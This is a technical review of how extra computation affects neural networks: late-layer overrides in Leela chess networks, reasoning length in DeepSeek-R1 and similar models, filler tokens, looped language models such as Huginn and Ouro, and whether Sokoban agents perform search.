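In the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and most of the correct first moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, which is neither a check nor a capture.

To measure this preference in each layer, Sandmann and colleagues used the hand-written evaluation terms of an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. These terms score features such as the safety of each king and the threats that each side makes. For a term c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over all legal moves, weighted by the probability π(m) that the layer gives to each move m:

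preference for c = Σ π(m) × (c after m − c before m).

For example, if a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

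To test whether this preference causes the losses, they then *steered* the network by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They calculated the direction that most changes the final policy's preference for a given term, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13. With this setting, the network solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The same setting also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose it.

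This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the losses, but the figure needs some care because puzzles reward sharp moves far more often than ordinary positions do, so any push towards aggression should help on them. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that the network had not solved after any layer, where there was no earlier solution to restore. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the successful directions simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices. Such preferences explained part of the effect, but three of the four safety-related terms worked better than those preferences would predict.

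Sandmann and colleagues ran a more specific test by steering much earlier in the network. With steering applied after layer 2 to favour attacks on the opponent's king, the network solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that the steering recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore worked mainly by weakening the late override, not by helping the earlier layers find a better solution.

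Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, behind a pawn capture with 35.8%. They traced the error to features that put too much weight on defensive concerns around one pawn, which are irrelevant when checkmate ends the game. This is only one position.

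### Why more layers can lose a right answer

Another layer can make a correct answer wrong, even though it could leave the answer unchanged, because it has no separate signal that the answer is correct. It applies the same learned weights to every position, and training adjusts those weights to reduce the average error of the final output.

Suppose a sacrifice is the leading move after layer 13 in 100 positions, but is correct in only 20 of them, and a quiet move is correct in the other 80. If the last layer cannot tell the two groups apart, always switching to the quiet move gets 80 positions right, while always keeping the sacrifice gets 20. Training will favour the switch, although it loses 20 correct answers. A better last layer would separate the groups, but a network of limited size cannot make every such distinction.

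Leela's results fit this explanation. The final layer greatly improves its play overall. On the solved puzzles, the policy read after layer 13 ranked the correct move first only 76.7% of the time. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, the layer-13 policy was closer than the final policy to the search result that training would have used as the target. Part of this difference comes from how the puzzles were selected, since a forgotten puzzle is by definition one that the final layer gets wrong.

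Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The training target would therefore have been right if these positions had appeared in training. This suggests that the preference for safety is a habit that works on most training positions and carries over to rare ones where it fails.

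Unlike overthinking in a looped network, this loss happens within the depth that the network always uses in training. Stopping one layer early would not fix it, because it would cost far more correct moves than it saved. Computation outside the network is a better remedy. When Sandmann and colleagues switched the tree search back on, the engine recovered nearly all the forgotten puzzles:

| Search budget (positions) | Solved with the final policy | Solved with the policy after layer 13 |
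|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search succeeds because it tries the sacrifice and evaluates the position that follows, where the value output usually indicates a win. The final policy gives the sacrifice a low probability, so the search takes longer to explore it.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran the patching and steering experiments on only one. They also don't know how that network's weights implement the preference for safety. Even so, their results show that a tester who finds look-ahead inside a network can't predict its choice from that alone, because the same later moves can be readable and causally important both when the network plays the winning move and when it rejects it. The tester also needs to know how the remaining layers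 use those later moves.

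## Language models: written reasoning, filler tokens and looped layers

Like Leela's policy network, an ordinary language model runs each of its layers once to produce an output. But each output is a single token, and the model takes its earlier tokens as input for the next one, so it can use more computation on a question by writing more text before it answers. An operator can also add computation by padding the prompt with filler tokens that carry no information, and a designer can add it by building a model that repeats some of its layers.

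Written reasoning, filler tokens and looped layers differ in how many dependent steps they allow. Each layer in a transformer takes input only from the outputs of lower layers, at the same position or earlier ones. A result can therefore pass through no more layers than the model has, regardless of the number of positions, unless something carries it from the last layers back to the first.

| Method | What one extra step adds | What it carries back to earlier layers |
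|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | A new token, after a full pass through the layers | The choice of token |
| Filler tokens | One more position, processed alongside the others | Nothing |
| Repeated layers | Another pass through the repeated layers at every position | The whole hidden state |
| Hidden state as the next input | A new position, after a full pass through the layers | The whole hidden state |

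### Written reasoning

Reward alone can teach a model to write at length before it answers. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started as a language model trained to predict text. The researchers gave it no examples of worked solutions. A fixed prompt asked for reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and a rule-based check rewarded those with the right answer and the right format. Training then compared each response with the rest of its group:

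advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right responses get an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right responses more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The reward doesn't depend on length, but if the longer responses in a group are right more often, training will favour longer responses.

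During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem. Voting over several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The average response grew steadily longer, and the model suddenly began to use "wait" more often. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) treats "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering what it has written.

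The Sokoban agent loses reward with every step it takes while pacing, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero receives the same reward for a correct answer after 500 tokens as after 20,000, so extra text isn't penalized until the response reaches its length limit. The researchers doubled that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, and both accuracy and length jumped. The old limit had probably cut off responses that would have ended in correct answers. The growth in length therefore depended partly on the limit the researchers chose, although they describe the growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation".

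Smaller open models show the same pattern. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), 80 rounds of similar training more than tripled the performance of DeepSeek-Math-7B, while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200. Mistral-Small-24B eventually solved more problems with one attempt than it had with eight before training.

Testing one model with and without written reasoning gives a better idea of how much the text itself contributes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the looped model Huginn-3.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 4.7% of them when told to give only the answer. When it could write out its reasoning, with the same number of loops, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring and 38.1% under more lenient scoring.

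Written steps are also easier to inspect than activations, but *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are not always faithful to the computation behind them. A correct intermediate result in the text does not show that the model uses it, just as finding a result with a probe does not. To find out, a tester has to change the text and see whether the answer changes to match.

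### When longer reasoning helps

Making a model write more does not by itself make it more accurate. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding models already trained to follow instructions for longer responses. Their responses grew much longer, but their accuracy stayed about the same. Without the length reward, reinforcement learning improved such models' accuracy even though their responses got shorter.

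Longer responses can also be a sign that training is going badly. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, most models hit the length limit on fewer than 5% of responses, and their finished responses grew steadily longer. Mistral-7B-v0.1 hit the limit often, and the length of its finished responses fluctuated. Average length alone would not distinguish this model from one that was learning to reason.

In 2026, Viakhirev and colleagues varied the number of tokens that three open models with about seven billion parameters could use. As this number grew, the accuracy of a model trained to reason in writing fell from 82% to zero. The accuracy of a model without such training fell from 100% to 47% when it had to think about problems it could already answer directly. Each figure comes from only 40 prompts, but the drops are too large to be chance. They resemble overthinking in looped networks, although Viakhirev and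 colleagues do not claim the mechanism is the same.

Response length seems to depend roughly on the type of task. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) compares response lengths before and after reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a model that judges other models' answers. Length grew most on reasoning questions, where accuracy also improved greatly, but barely grew on chat and fell slightly on safety questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far longer responses on the same benchmark and did worse on everything except reasoning.

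These averages do not show that a model writes more on the harder problems within a category. Even if it does, a model that cannot find an answer may keep writing until it reaches the limit, which would make its responses longest on hard problems whether or not the extra text helped. As in Sokoban, a better test would run each problem at several fixed budgets and count how many problems the model solves only with a larger budget and how many only with a smaller one.

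### Filler tokens

Filler tokens give a model more positions to compute at without letting it write down intermediate results. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues introduced *pause tokens*, learnable tokens added to the input so that the transformer can do more computation before it produces output (Chen, 2026, *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*). Models benefited when they were both pre-trained and fine-tuned with pause tokens. In the same year, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman) replaced written reasoning with rows of dots. With the dots, transformers solved two artificial problems that they could not solve by answering immediately, but they needed specific, dense supervision to learn to use them.

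The dots help because every layer can do separate work at every position. Suppose a model has to find out whether any two of 20 numbers add up to 100. With 190 dots, one for each possible pair, each position could check one pair and the final position could collect the results. All the checks happen in the same few layers, so the extra positions add computation but no depth.

Filler tokens are much less useful when each step needs the result of the one before. A model that follows a chain of 40 links one at a time needs at least 40 successive lookups, and if it has fewer than 40 layers, adding filler tokens can't make up the difference. A parallel method can sometimes reduce the number of successive steps, as in the graph networks whose reach doubled with each layer. Filler tokens can provide working space for such a method, but the model still has to learn it in training.

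More recent models can use filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. Filler tokens raised its accuracy from about 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem statement several times helped about as much. Repetition also provides something filler doesn't, because a transformer can't use later words when it first processes a word, but it can use the whole first copy of the problem when it processes the second.

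The gain in accuracy from filler tokens does not show what the model computes at those positions. Brinkmann and colleagues swapped the contents of comma positions between trees and showed that their tree transformer used those positions as working memory. Swapping the contents of filler positions between problems would test in the same way whether a large model stores useful results there.

### Huginn, Ouro and the gain from looping

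A looped language model repeats some of its layers before it produces each token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn-3.5B, a looped model with eight distinct layers. Two layers prepare the input, four form the loop, and two turn the result into a prediction. With 32 iterations, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. The loop starts from a random state and receives the prepared input at every iteration.

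Huginn learned during training to produce text after different numbers of iterations. According to *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026), each training step used a random number of iterations, and gradients passed through only the last eight. The average number of iterations per step was 32. At inference, Huginn can run for 50 or more iterations, but according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), each loop adds another full pass through the repeated layers and, in standard implementations, uses more memory.

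Repeating layers avoids the narrow channel of written text. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so its choice of one token passes on at most 16 bits. Its hidden state has 5,280 numbers at each position. Other designs keep the idea of adding positions but pass on hidden states instead of words. A method called Coconut feeds the last hidden state back as the next input. The model in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) has a block of learned positions E and refines them all together:

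h(t) = f(E + h(t−1)),

where h(t) is the hidden state at those positions after t repetitions and f is the whole language model, which can also look back at the question.

Ouro repeats its entire stack of layers four times and receives the prompt only once, at the start. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens. The model makes a prediction after every loop, and an exit gate assigns a probability p(t) to stopping there, much as in PonderNet. For each token, training minimizes

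Σ p(t) × loss(t) − β × H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the exit probabilities, which is highest when they are spread evenly over the loops. Without the entropy term, the gate would tend to choose the last loop every time. Later loops usually start out slightly better, so the gate shifts probability towards them. They then receive more training and improve further, which makes the gate favour them even more. In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop would lower the loss on a token by more than about 0.005.

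Ouro's two versions matched ordinary models with four and eight billion parameters on most benchmarks. They needed fewer parameters but not less computation, because four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about as much computation as one pass through 5.6 billion. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but the looped ones were much better at combining facts.

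*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trained Ouro with rewards on its intermediate loops. The 2.6-billion-parameter version solved eight of the 30 problems on the 2026 AIME (26.7%), compared with one (3.3%) for the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B. The models also differed in their training, so looping may account for only part of the difference.

*LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes a better-controlled comparison, using models that also process images. It trained a looped model with 32 distinct layers and an ordinary 32-layer model of the same width on the same amount of data. On MMStar, a test of image understanding, the looped model scored 63.5% and the ordinary one 55.3%. An ordinary model with about four times as many parameters scored 61.3% and took slightly more computation to train, though it beat the looped model on three of the eight benchmarks.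 Repeating layers can therefore be worth the computation, but these results compare different models and do not show that a trained model improves when it runs for longer.

### More loops than in training

Ouro was trained with four loops, and running it for more did not improve its next-word predictions on mathematics problems. Olszowiec and colleagues ran it for six loops and measured how well each loop predicted the next word. The 1.4-billion-parameter version peaked at 60.5% and fell to 58.0% by the sixth loop. Versions tuned for written reasoning were usually best at the first or second loop. This test measures how well the model reads a prompt, so a different loop could be best for solving the problem. But Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro's answers to harmful requests kept getting safer with more loops, even beyond four.

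Huginn's accuracy on the same reading test rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over 16 iterations. It reached 95% of that gain by the eighth to tenth iteration and then leveled off.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, traced this kind of difference to how much of the old state survives each loop. They wrote the update as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + nonlinear terms,

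where x is the hidden state, e is the embedded prompt, and A and B are matrices. They then trained small models in which A was a single number ρ. If ρ is 0.25, only 0.25⁴ = 0.4% of a state survives four loops by this direct route. If ρ is 1, all of it survives, and each loop adds something new on top.

The training runs used eight loops on average and never more than 16. With ρ = 1, the hidden state kept growing after 16 loops and the model's predictions got worse. With ρ = 0.25, the size of the hidden state and the quality of the predictions stayed about the same up to 128 loops. Because little else differed between the models, this is good evidence that letting the old state fade prevents extra loops from making predictions worse. But the stable model did not keep improving, so stability alone did not make the extra loops useful.

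### Deeper chains of facts

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested looped models on questions that require combining facts, a task on which extra loops should help. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" without writing anything down, a model has to find John Lennon first and then Yoko Ono. An ordinary transformer can fail even if it knows both facts. If it stores the fact about Lennon's spouse only in its early layers, those layers have already run by the time later layers identify Lennon as the performer. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can then look up the second fact.

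Kohli and colleagues tested this with invented entities and relations. They taught four-layer models all the individual facts but kept 5% of them out of every training example that combined two facts. An ordinary model failed completely on questions that combined these held-out facts. A model that looped its layers twice learned to answer many of these questions, and one with four loops learned much faster.

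Using the logit lens, they found that the intermediate entity became readable first in the looped model, and the final answer appeared in later layers. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does the same amount of computation as four layers looped twice, also found the intermediate entity but could not complete the second lookup. These results are the clearest evidence here of a looped language model taking separate reasoning steps internally, although the model is tiny and the world it was trained on is artificial.

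For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues started with two-fact questions and added a longer length whenever the model reached 95% accuracy on the current one. They then tested whether more loops allowed the model to solve chains longer than any in its training. Extra loops helped only if the model had trained with more than four. To compare models fairly, they also trained several of them on chains of up to 12 facts:

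| Loops in training | Longest chains solved with extra loops |
|---|---|
| 6 | 14 facts |
| 8 | 19 facts |
| Random, between 2 and 8 | 19 facts |

When each model trained on the longest chains it could learn, the model with eight loops learned chains of 16 facts and could also handle chains of 24. The model with random numbers of loops handled even longer chains.

Kohli and colleagues measured the model's score for the correct entity minus its score for the strongest competitor. For chains of every length, this margin rose with each loop to a maximum and then fell. The maximum was lower for longer chains, so the model had less room for error where it needed the most loops. Training with random numbers of loops slowed the decline, but going beyond 15 loops still brought no further improvement. Feeding the input back in at every loop had solved the problem for mazes and prefix sums, but it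 did not solve it here.

A rule that stopped the model once successive predictions were nearly the same often stopped it too early, while it was still uncertain. Kohli and colleagues got better results by also requiring a confident prediction.

### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

Researchers have to look for signs of intermediate steps in Huginn using ordinary problems, because it was not trained on chains of invented facts. Lu and colleagues used short arithmetic problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model works step by step, 6 should rise in its ranking of possible tokens before 7 does. They tracked the ranks of the intermediate result and the answer on 67 problems that Huginn had answered correctly without writing any reasoning.

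Both numbers rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final answer generally ranked higher. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth iteration, which might mean the model was using the intermediate result to revise its answer. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a hidden chain of reasoning.

This result does not rule out hidden steps. Huginn solved only 19% of these sums, so it may have recalled the answers to the few it got right. Each iteration also has four layers, which could complete both steps before the next reading. The readings also depended on the lens and the layer. On the output of the fourth looped layer, the ordinary logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while a version that first applied Huginn's two final layers gave digits. For the first looped layer, the ordinary lens worked better. Lu and colleagues did not change any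 activations, so their experiment tests only what the lenses can decode, which may differ from what the model uses.

Extra iterations did little for Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K when it could not write out its reasoning:

| Iterations | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.11% |
| 8 | 4.47% |
| 16 | 4.78% |
| 32 | 4.93% |
| 64 | 4.70% |
| 256 | 4.62% |

Huginn solved about 24 more of the 1,319 test problems with 32 iterations than with four. Geiping and colleagues had reported dramatic improvements on reasoning tasks from extra iterations. Both findings could be right if the loop mainly helps Huginn write better reasoning, because Lu and colleagues had prevented it from writing out its reasoning.

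Most words are fixed even earlier in other looped models. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight models and recorded the iteration after which the most likely token no longer changed. In six of them, including all four versions of Ouro, 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer were final after the first iteration. In Huginn, 33% were final after the first iteration and 90% after eight to 11. The later iterations may still matter, because many words in an answer are easy to predict and a single changed digit can make the answer right or wrong.

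The models did not change their choices more often on harder mathematics problems. The number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels of one collection. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, with 1.3 changes per token for one-digit numbers and 1.7 for three-digit numbers. Ouro's exit gate typically stopped the computation three or four loops after the model had settled on a choice.

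Blayney and colleagues looked at what the layers do within each loop. In ordinary transformers, some groups of layers tend to mix information between tokens, others build representations useful for other tasks, and the last ones refine the prediction of the next word. Ouro and several other looped models go through a similar sequence in every loop. In Ouro's later loops, the early layers turn the refined prediction back into a more general representation, which later layers then refine again. Huginn also repeats a cycle, but its pattern does not match any ordinary model they examined.

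A repeated cycle of layer activity could mean that the loops refine the same answer, or that they compute step by step, with each loop applying the same operation to a new intermediate result, as in carrying digits during addition. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what information changes from one loop to the next, and the pattern of layer activity does not show that.

### Whether Huginn settles, and what a repair achieved

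Three groups have measured whether Huginn's hidden state settles, and their results conflict:

| Researchers | What they measured | Result for Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Viakhirev and colleagues | Whether movement per iteration died away, for 2,585 tokens | It did so for no token |
| Blayney and colleagues | Distance from the state after 128 iterations | It shrank quickly, and the vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point |
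| Olszowiec and colleagues | Whether the last steps were less than a quarter as large as the first, over 16 iterations | They were for at least 98% of tokens |

Olszowiec and colleagues used a lenient criterion. A state whose steps shrank to a fifth of their original size and then stayed that size would pass, even though it never stopped moving. Their result could therefore be compatible with that of Viakhirev and colleagues. Blayney and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, because a state that keeps moving at the same rate cannot also stay at a fixed point. The obvious way to resolve this is to measure the same layer on the same prompts. Until then, the claim that Huginn never settles is doubtful.

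Huginn's starting state seems to matter little. When Olszowiec and colleagues added noise 50 times as large as the starting state at the last position of the prompt, Huginn's wording changed, but it was no more likely to produce broken text or refuse a request. Ouro produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was only four times as large as the state. Ouro is probably more sensitive because it receives the prompt only once, while Huginn receives it again at every iteration.

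Running Huginn for more iterations can make it fail at some simple tasks. On a test of carrying in addition, Viakhirev and colleagues measured 31% accuracy after four iterations, 69% after eight and zero from 32 onwards, where the model gave the same wrong token for every input. Its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed over the same range, so the effect depends on the task and perhaps on the prompt.

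They repaired this with a small set of extra weights in the looped layers. Training minimized

‖z(r) − z₀(8)‖ / ‖z₀(8)‖,

where z(r) is the repaired model's state after r iterations, with r chosen at random between 16 and 128, and z₀(8) is the original model's state after eight. The repaired model thus learned to stay close to a state that the original reached early. Training used two toy tasks, finding the smallest digit and finding the first letter, and needed no correct answers.

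The repair also raised accuracy on other tasks. Accuracy on copying digits after 128 iterations rose from zero to 100% in all ten training runs, and accuracy on repeating letters rose from zero to 51%. Accuracy on the carrying test reached about 60%, but most of those answers did not depend on the input, so Viakhirev and colleagues do not count them as restored computation.

The repair made extra iterations safer, but no repaired model did better at any number of iterations than the original had at its best. They also tried to teach Huginn to follow a chain of pointers, a task that needs many steps, and its accuracy stayed at chance with every method they tried. The fixed-point objective that had helped their small Sudoku network did not help Huginn, and when they trained Huginn on it alone, the model gave the same answer to everything.

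### Less detail than for the small networks

Researchers have identified which channels in the Sokoban network hold a plan and which kernels extend it, and they fixed a failure on large boards by strengthening those kernels. The studies of Huginn and Ouro describe when a prediction stops changing, how far the state moves and which stages of processing repeat. They do not identify parts comparable to those channels and kernels, or the intermediate results that one loop passes to the next.

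Experiments on LoopVL show that a model's accuracy can depend on later loops even when nobody knows what those loops compute. Qian and colleagues let the model update its representation of the image in the first of its two main cycles, then kept that representation fixed in the second. This lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks they tested. They also trained a separate model with the same restriction, so that it could learn to work around it, but it was still less accurate than the unrestricted model.

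Language models are difficult to interpret partly because language has nothing like the Sokoban board, whose squares and rules suggest where to look and which concepts to look for. Researchers usually do not know which intermediate results a model would use to solve a word problem, or where it would store them. Kohli and colleagues could follow their model's steps because they had built the chain of facts themselves.

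A similar test on a large looped model would replace the internal representation of "John Lennon" with that of another performer and check whether the answer changes to that performer's spouse. Repeating the replacement at different iterations would show when the model uses the intermediate result. But the model must first solve such problems reliably without writing out its reasoning, and Huginn does not yet do this even for two-step sums.

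## Judging whether the mechanism is search

The researchers who have studied DRC networks most closely describe similar mechanisms in different terms. Bush and colleagues concluded that their network plans by something close to bidirectional search, extending several routes at once from both boxes and targets. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not search explicitly. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they then found counterparts in the weights to several parts of a search algorithm and called the network a mesa-optimizer.

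The three papers' conclusions are not independent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three, and he wrote the last two with Taufeeque, Tucker and Gleave. Bush and colleagues trained their own network, but the last two papers study the same one, so the denial of search and the mesa-optimizer claim are about the same weights. Both the evidence and the standard for calling something search changed between those two papers.

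### Competing standards

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They objected that the usual definitions require a particular mechanism, explicit look-ahead with a model, when what matters is the foresight it produces. They asked whether a definition should deny that a network is planning if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. The answer hardly matters for predicting how well the network plays, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the network would do with more time, because a perfect imitation might run in a single pass and gain nothing from a second.

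Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They note that definitions in classical AI and neuroscience are very similar. The usual definition in reinforcement learning also requires an explicit model of the environment. They drop that requirement, so the agent can predict consequences by any method.

Taufeeque and colleagues' earlier paper uses a stricter definition of search, which requires several competing plans and a choice between them by predicted value. A network that built one plan and repaired it whenever it predicted trouble would be planning by Bush and colleagues' standard but not searching by this one, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

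The analysis of the weights uses a list of parts instead. Taufeeque and colleagues say a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a transition model, a heuristic that decides what to expand next, and a value function that chooses the final plan. In A\*, for example, the heuristic adds the distance covered to an estimate of the distance left, and the final choice uses the actual length of the path. This list is easy to check against weights, but a network could have all four parts without combining them into a search.

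| Standard | Requirement | Evidence from DRC networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Generalizes to new situations | Small loss with seven boxes instead of four | Met |
| Behaviour | Learns from little data | Small gap between training and test levels after 10,000 levels | Met |
| Behaviour | Uses extra time | Solves about five points more medium levels | Met |
| Planning | Forms plans | Probes and single channels predict distant moves | Met |
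| Planning | Evaluates plans by their consequences | Drops some routes that would block a corridor, shown mainly in examples | Partly met |
| Planning | Acts on plans | Editing the box plan changes what the agent does | Met |
| Comparison of plans | Holds competing plans | Two routes for one box are active together; rival plans for a whole level have not been found | Partly met |
| Comparison of plans | Evaluates each plan's outcome | No separate value found for each plan | Not shown |
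| Comparison of plans | Selects the best plan | The strongest direction wins at a square, but strength is not predicted reward | Partly met |
| Parts of a search | States | Handles each box separately, with no known picture of the whole board after a push | Partly met |
| Parts of a search | Transition model | Kernels encode how a push moves a box, and walls stop them | Met for single boxes |
| Parts of a search | Expansion heuristic | Straight moves come before turns; the pull towards boxes and targets is unexplained | Partly met |
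| Parts of a search | Value function | Activations carry good and bad news along a path but are poor estimates of reward | Partly met |

The network meets all the behavioural requirements, but these are the easiest to meet without search. Most of the doubtful entries are about evaluation, meaning whether the network predicts what a plan would lead to and chooses on that basis.

### The missing value of each plan

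The DRC outputs a value estimate for its present situation. If it compared plans by expected reward, its activations might also contain a separate value for each plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for such values with linear probes trained to reproduce the network's own estimate:

| What the probe reads | Share of variance explained, depending on layer |
|---|---|
| A whole layer | 97.7% to 99.7% |
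| The average of each channel over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| One square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

They then inspected the single-square predictions to see whether squares on different routes carried the values of different plans, and found no such pattern.

The second row helps to explain the first. Averaging over the board discards all information about where an activation was, yet the probe performs almost as well, so it must be using a total. This supports the researchers' suggestion that the probe counts the squares the agent will step on. Such a count would not show which of two routes is better.

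The probes' failure to find values for individual plans is weak evidence that the network has none. Their training labels gave only the value of the current situation, not the value of a rejected route. A researcher could obtain such labels by forcing the agent down each of two routes and recording the reward, and could then train a probe to predict the difference in reward from the activations before the agent chose.

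Taufeeque and colleagues' other reason for doubting search was that the number of positions A\* examined hardly predicted how many thinking steps the network needed. They report no correlation in the main text but a weak one in the plot's caption. Their A\* program estimated the remaining work by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target, ignoring walls.

We could conclude little about whether the network searches even from a clear absence of correlation, because A\* examines positions one at a time and the DRC updates every square at once. A tree with two branches at every junction and a depth of ten contains 2,047 positions, but a parallel search covers it in ten rounds. A corridor that runs 20 squares from the start with no junctions contains only 21 positions, but takes 20 rounds. The time a parallel search needs depends more on distance than on the number of alternatives, which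 would fit the weak evidence that levels needing more thinking steps have longer solutions. A\* also examines arrangements of the whole board, whereas the known mechanism extends a route for each box separately.

The earlier paper gave another reason against search, which was that its authors had found no plans represented simultaneously and no mechanism for deciding between them. Their later work on the same network found both, at least for two routes for one box, so this reason no longer holds. It remains unclear whether the mechanism chooses between plans by their predicted outcomes.

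### Path activations as values

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations marking a path also serve as its value. More precisely, they compare them to a Q function, which gives the expected return Q(s, a) from taking action a in state s. For a fixed environment like Sokoban, the best possible Q function satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The equation passes information backwards, so a reward or a dead end many moves away changes the value of the first move. Something similar happens in the network when a wall at a dead end reverses the choice of direction at an earlier junction. This is the best evidence that the activations do the work of a value function.

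However, the quantities the network compares are seriously flawed as estimates of reward. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value. Yet in the test with two hand-written routes, the network chose a 13-square route over a seven-square one, although the longer route would incur at least 0.6 more in penalties. The network chose the shorter route when the researchers gave that route a head start, leaving it two squares to go while the longer route had three. The network's usual preference for short routes therefore comes from the timing, not from the quantities it compares.

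This test used one level and a hand-written starting state, which is too little to show that path activations ignore length. The same researchers found that activations fade as a path grows on large boards, roughly as a discounted value would. If some fading also happens on ordinary boards, the activations do contain information about length. An experiment could settle this by measuring activation strength at the box for many naturally formed routes and separating the effects of length, turns and arrival time.

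In a talk, Taufeeque and colleagues said they had found "sort of a value function", and "sort of" is a fair qualification. The activations rank the directions at a square partly by what lies further along each one. But the ranking also depends on how straight the route is, and the network is biased towards down over right regardless of the level. Nobody has shown that the strength of a path predicts the reward from following it.

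The competition between directions does appear early enough in training to help explain the benefit of extra time. Taufeeque and colleagues measured how strongly each direction's channels act on themselves (s) and on those of other directions (c), and calculated

(s − c) / (|s| + |c|).

This measure rose from about −1 to +1 at around 19 million game steps, less than 1% of the way through training. Most of the benefit from thinking steps was present by 70 million game steps. The measure exaggerates the jump, because it equals +1 whenever s is positive and c is negative, however small they are. The weights kept growing long afterwards. Many other abilities also develop in this period, so the order of events is only weak evidence of a causal link. A direct test would cut the competing connections and measure how much of the gain from six thinking steps remained on ordinary levels.

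### A local rule that settles

A more modest account is that the network does no search and only applies the same small rule at every square, repeatedly, until the pattern stops changing. Marks spread from boxes and targets, walls cancel them, neighbouring marks support each other, and conflicting marks compete.

Much of the evidence fits a local rule applied repeatedly. Routes grow at both ends and in parallel because the rule operates everywhere at once. Distant facts take longer to matter because each application moves information one square. Long routes fail when the marks fade, and extra time stops helping once the pattern has settled. When the researchers multiplied the kernels by 1.4 on a very large level, part of the plan got stuck in a loop and the other activations changed rapidly and randomly. A repeated rule can easily behave like this when its feedback is too strong.

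But a local rule can also be a search algorithm. Give the target the number 0 and let every other open square repeatedly take the value

1 + the smallest number among its neighbours,

starting from a very large number. After k rounds, every square within k steps of the target has its correct distance. A walker who always moves to the neighbour with the smallest number then follows a shortest path. This is breadth-first search carried out in parallel. The rule never lists a complete plan, and it stops changing once it has finished. Calling the Sokoban mechanism a local rule therefore does not show that it is not search.

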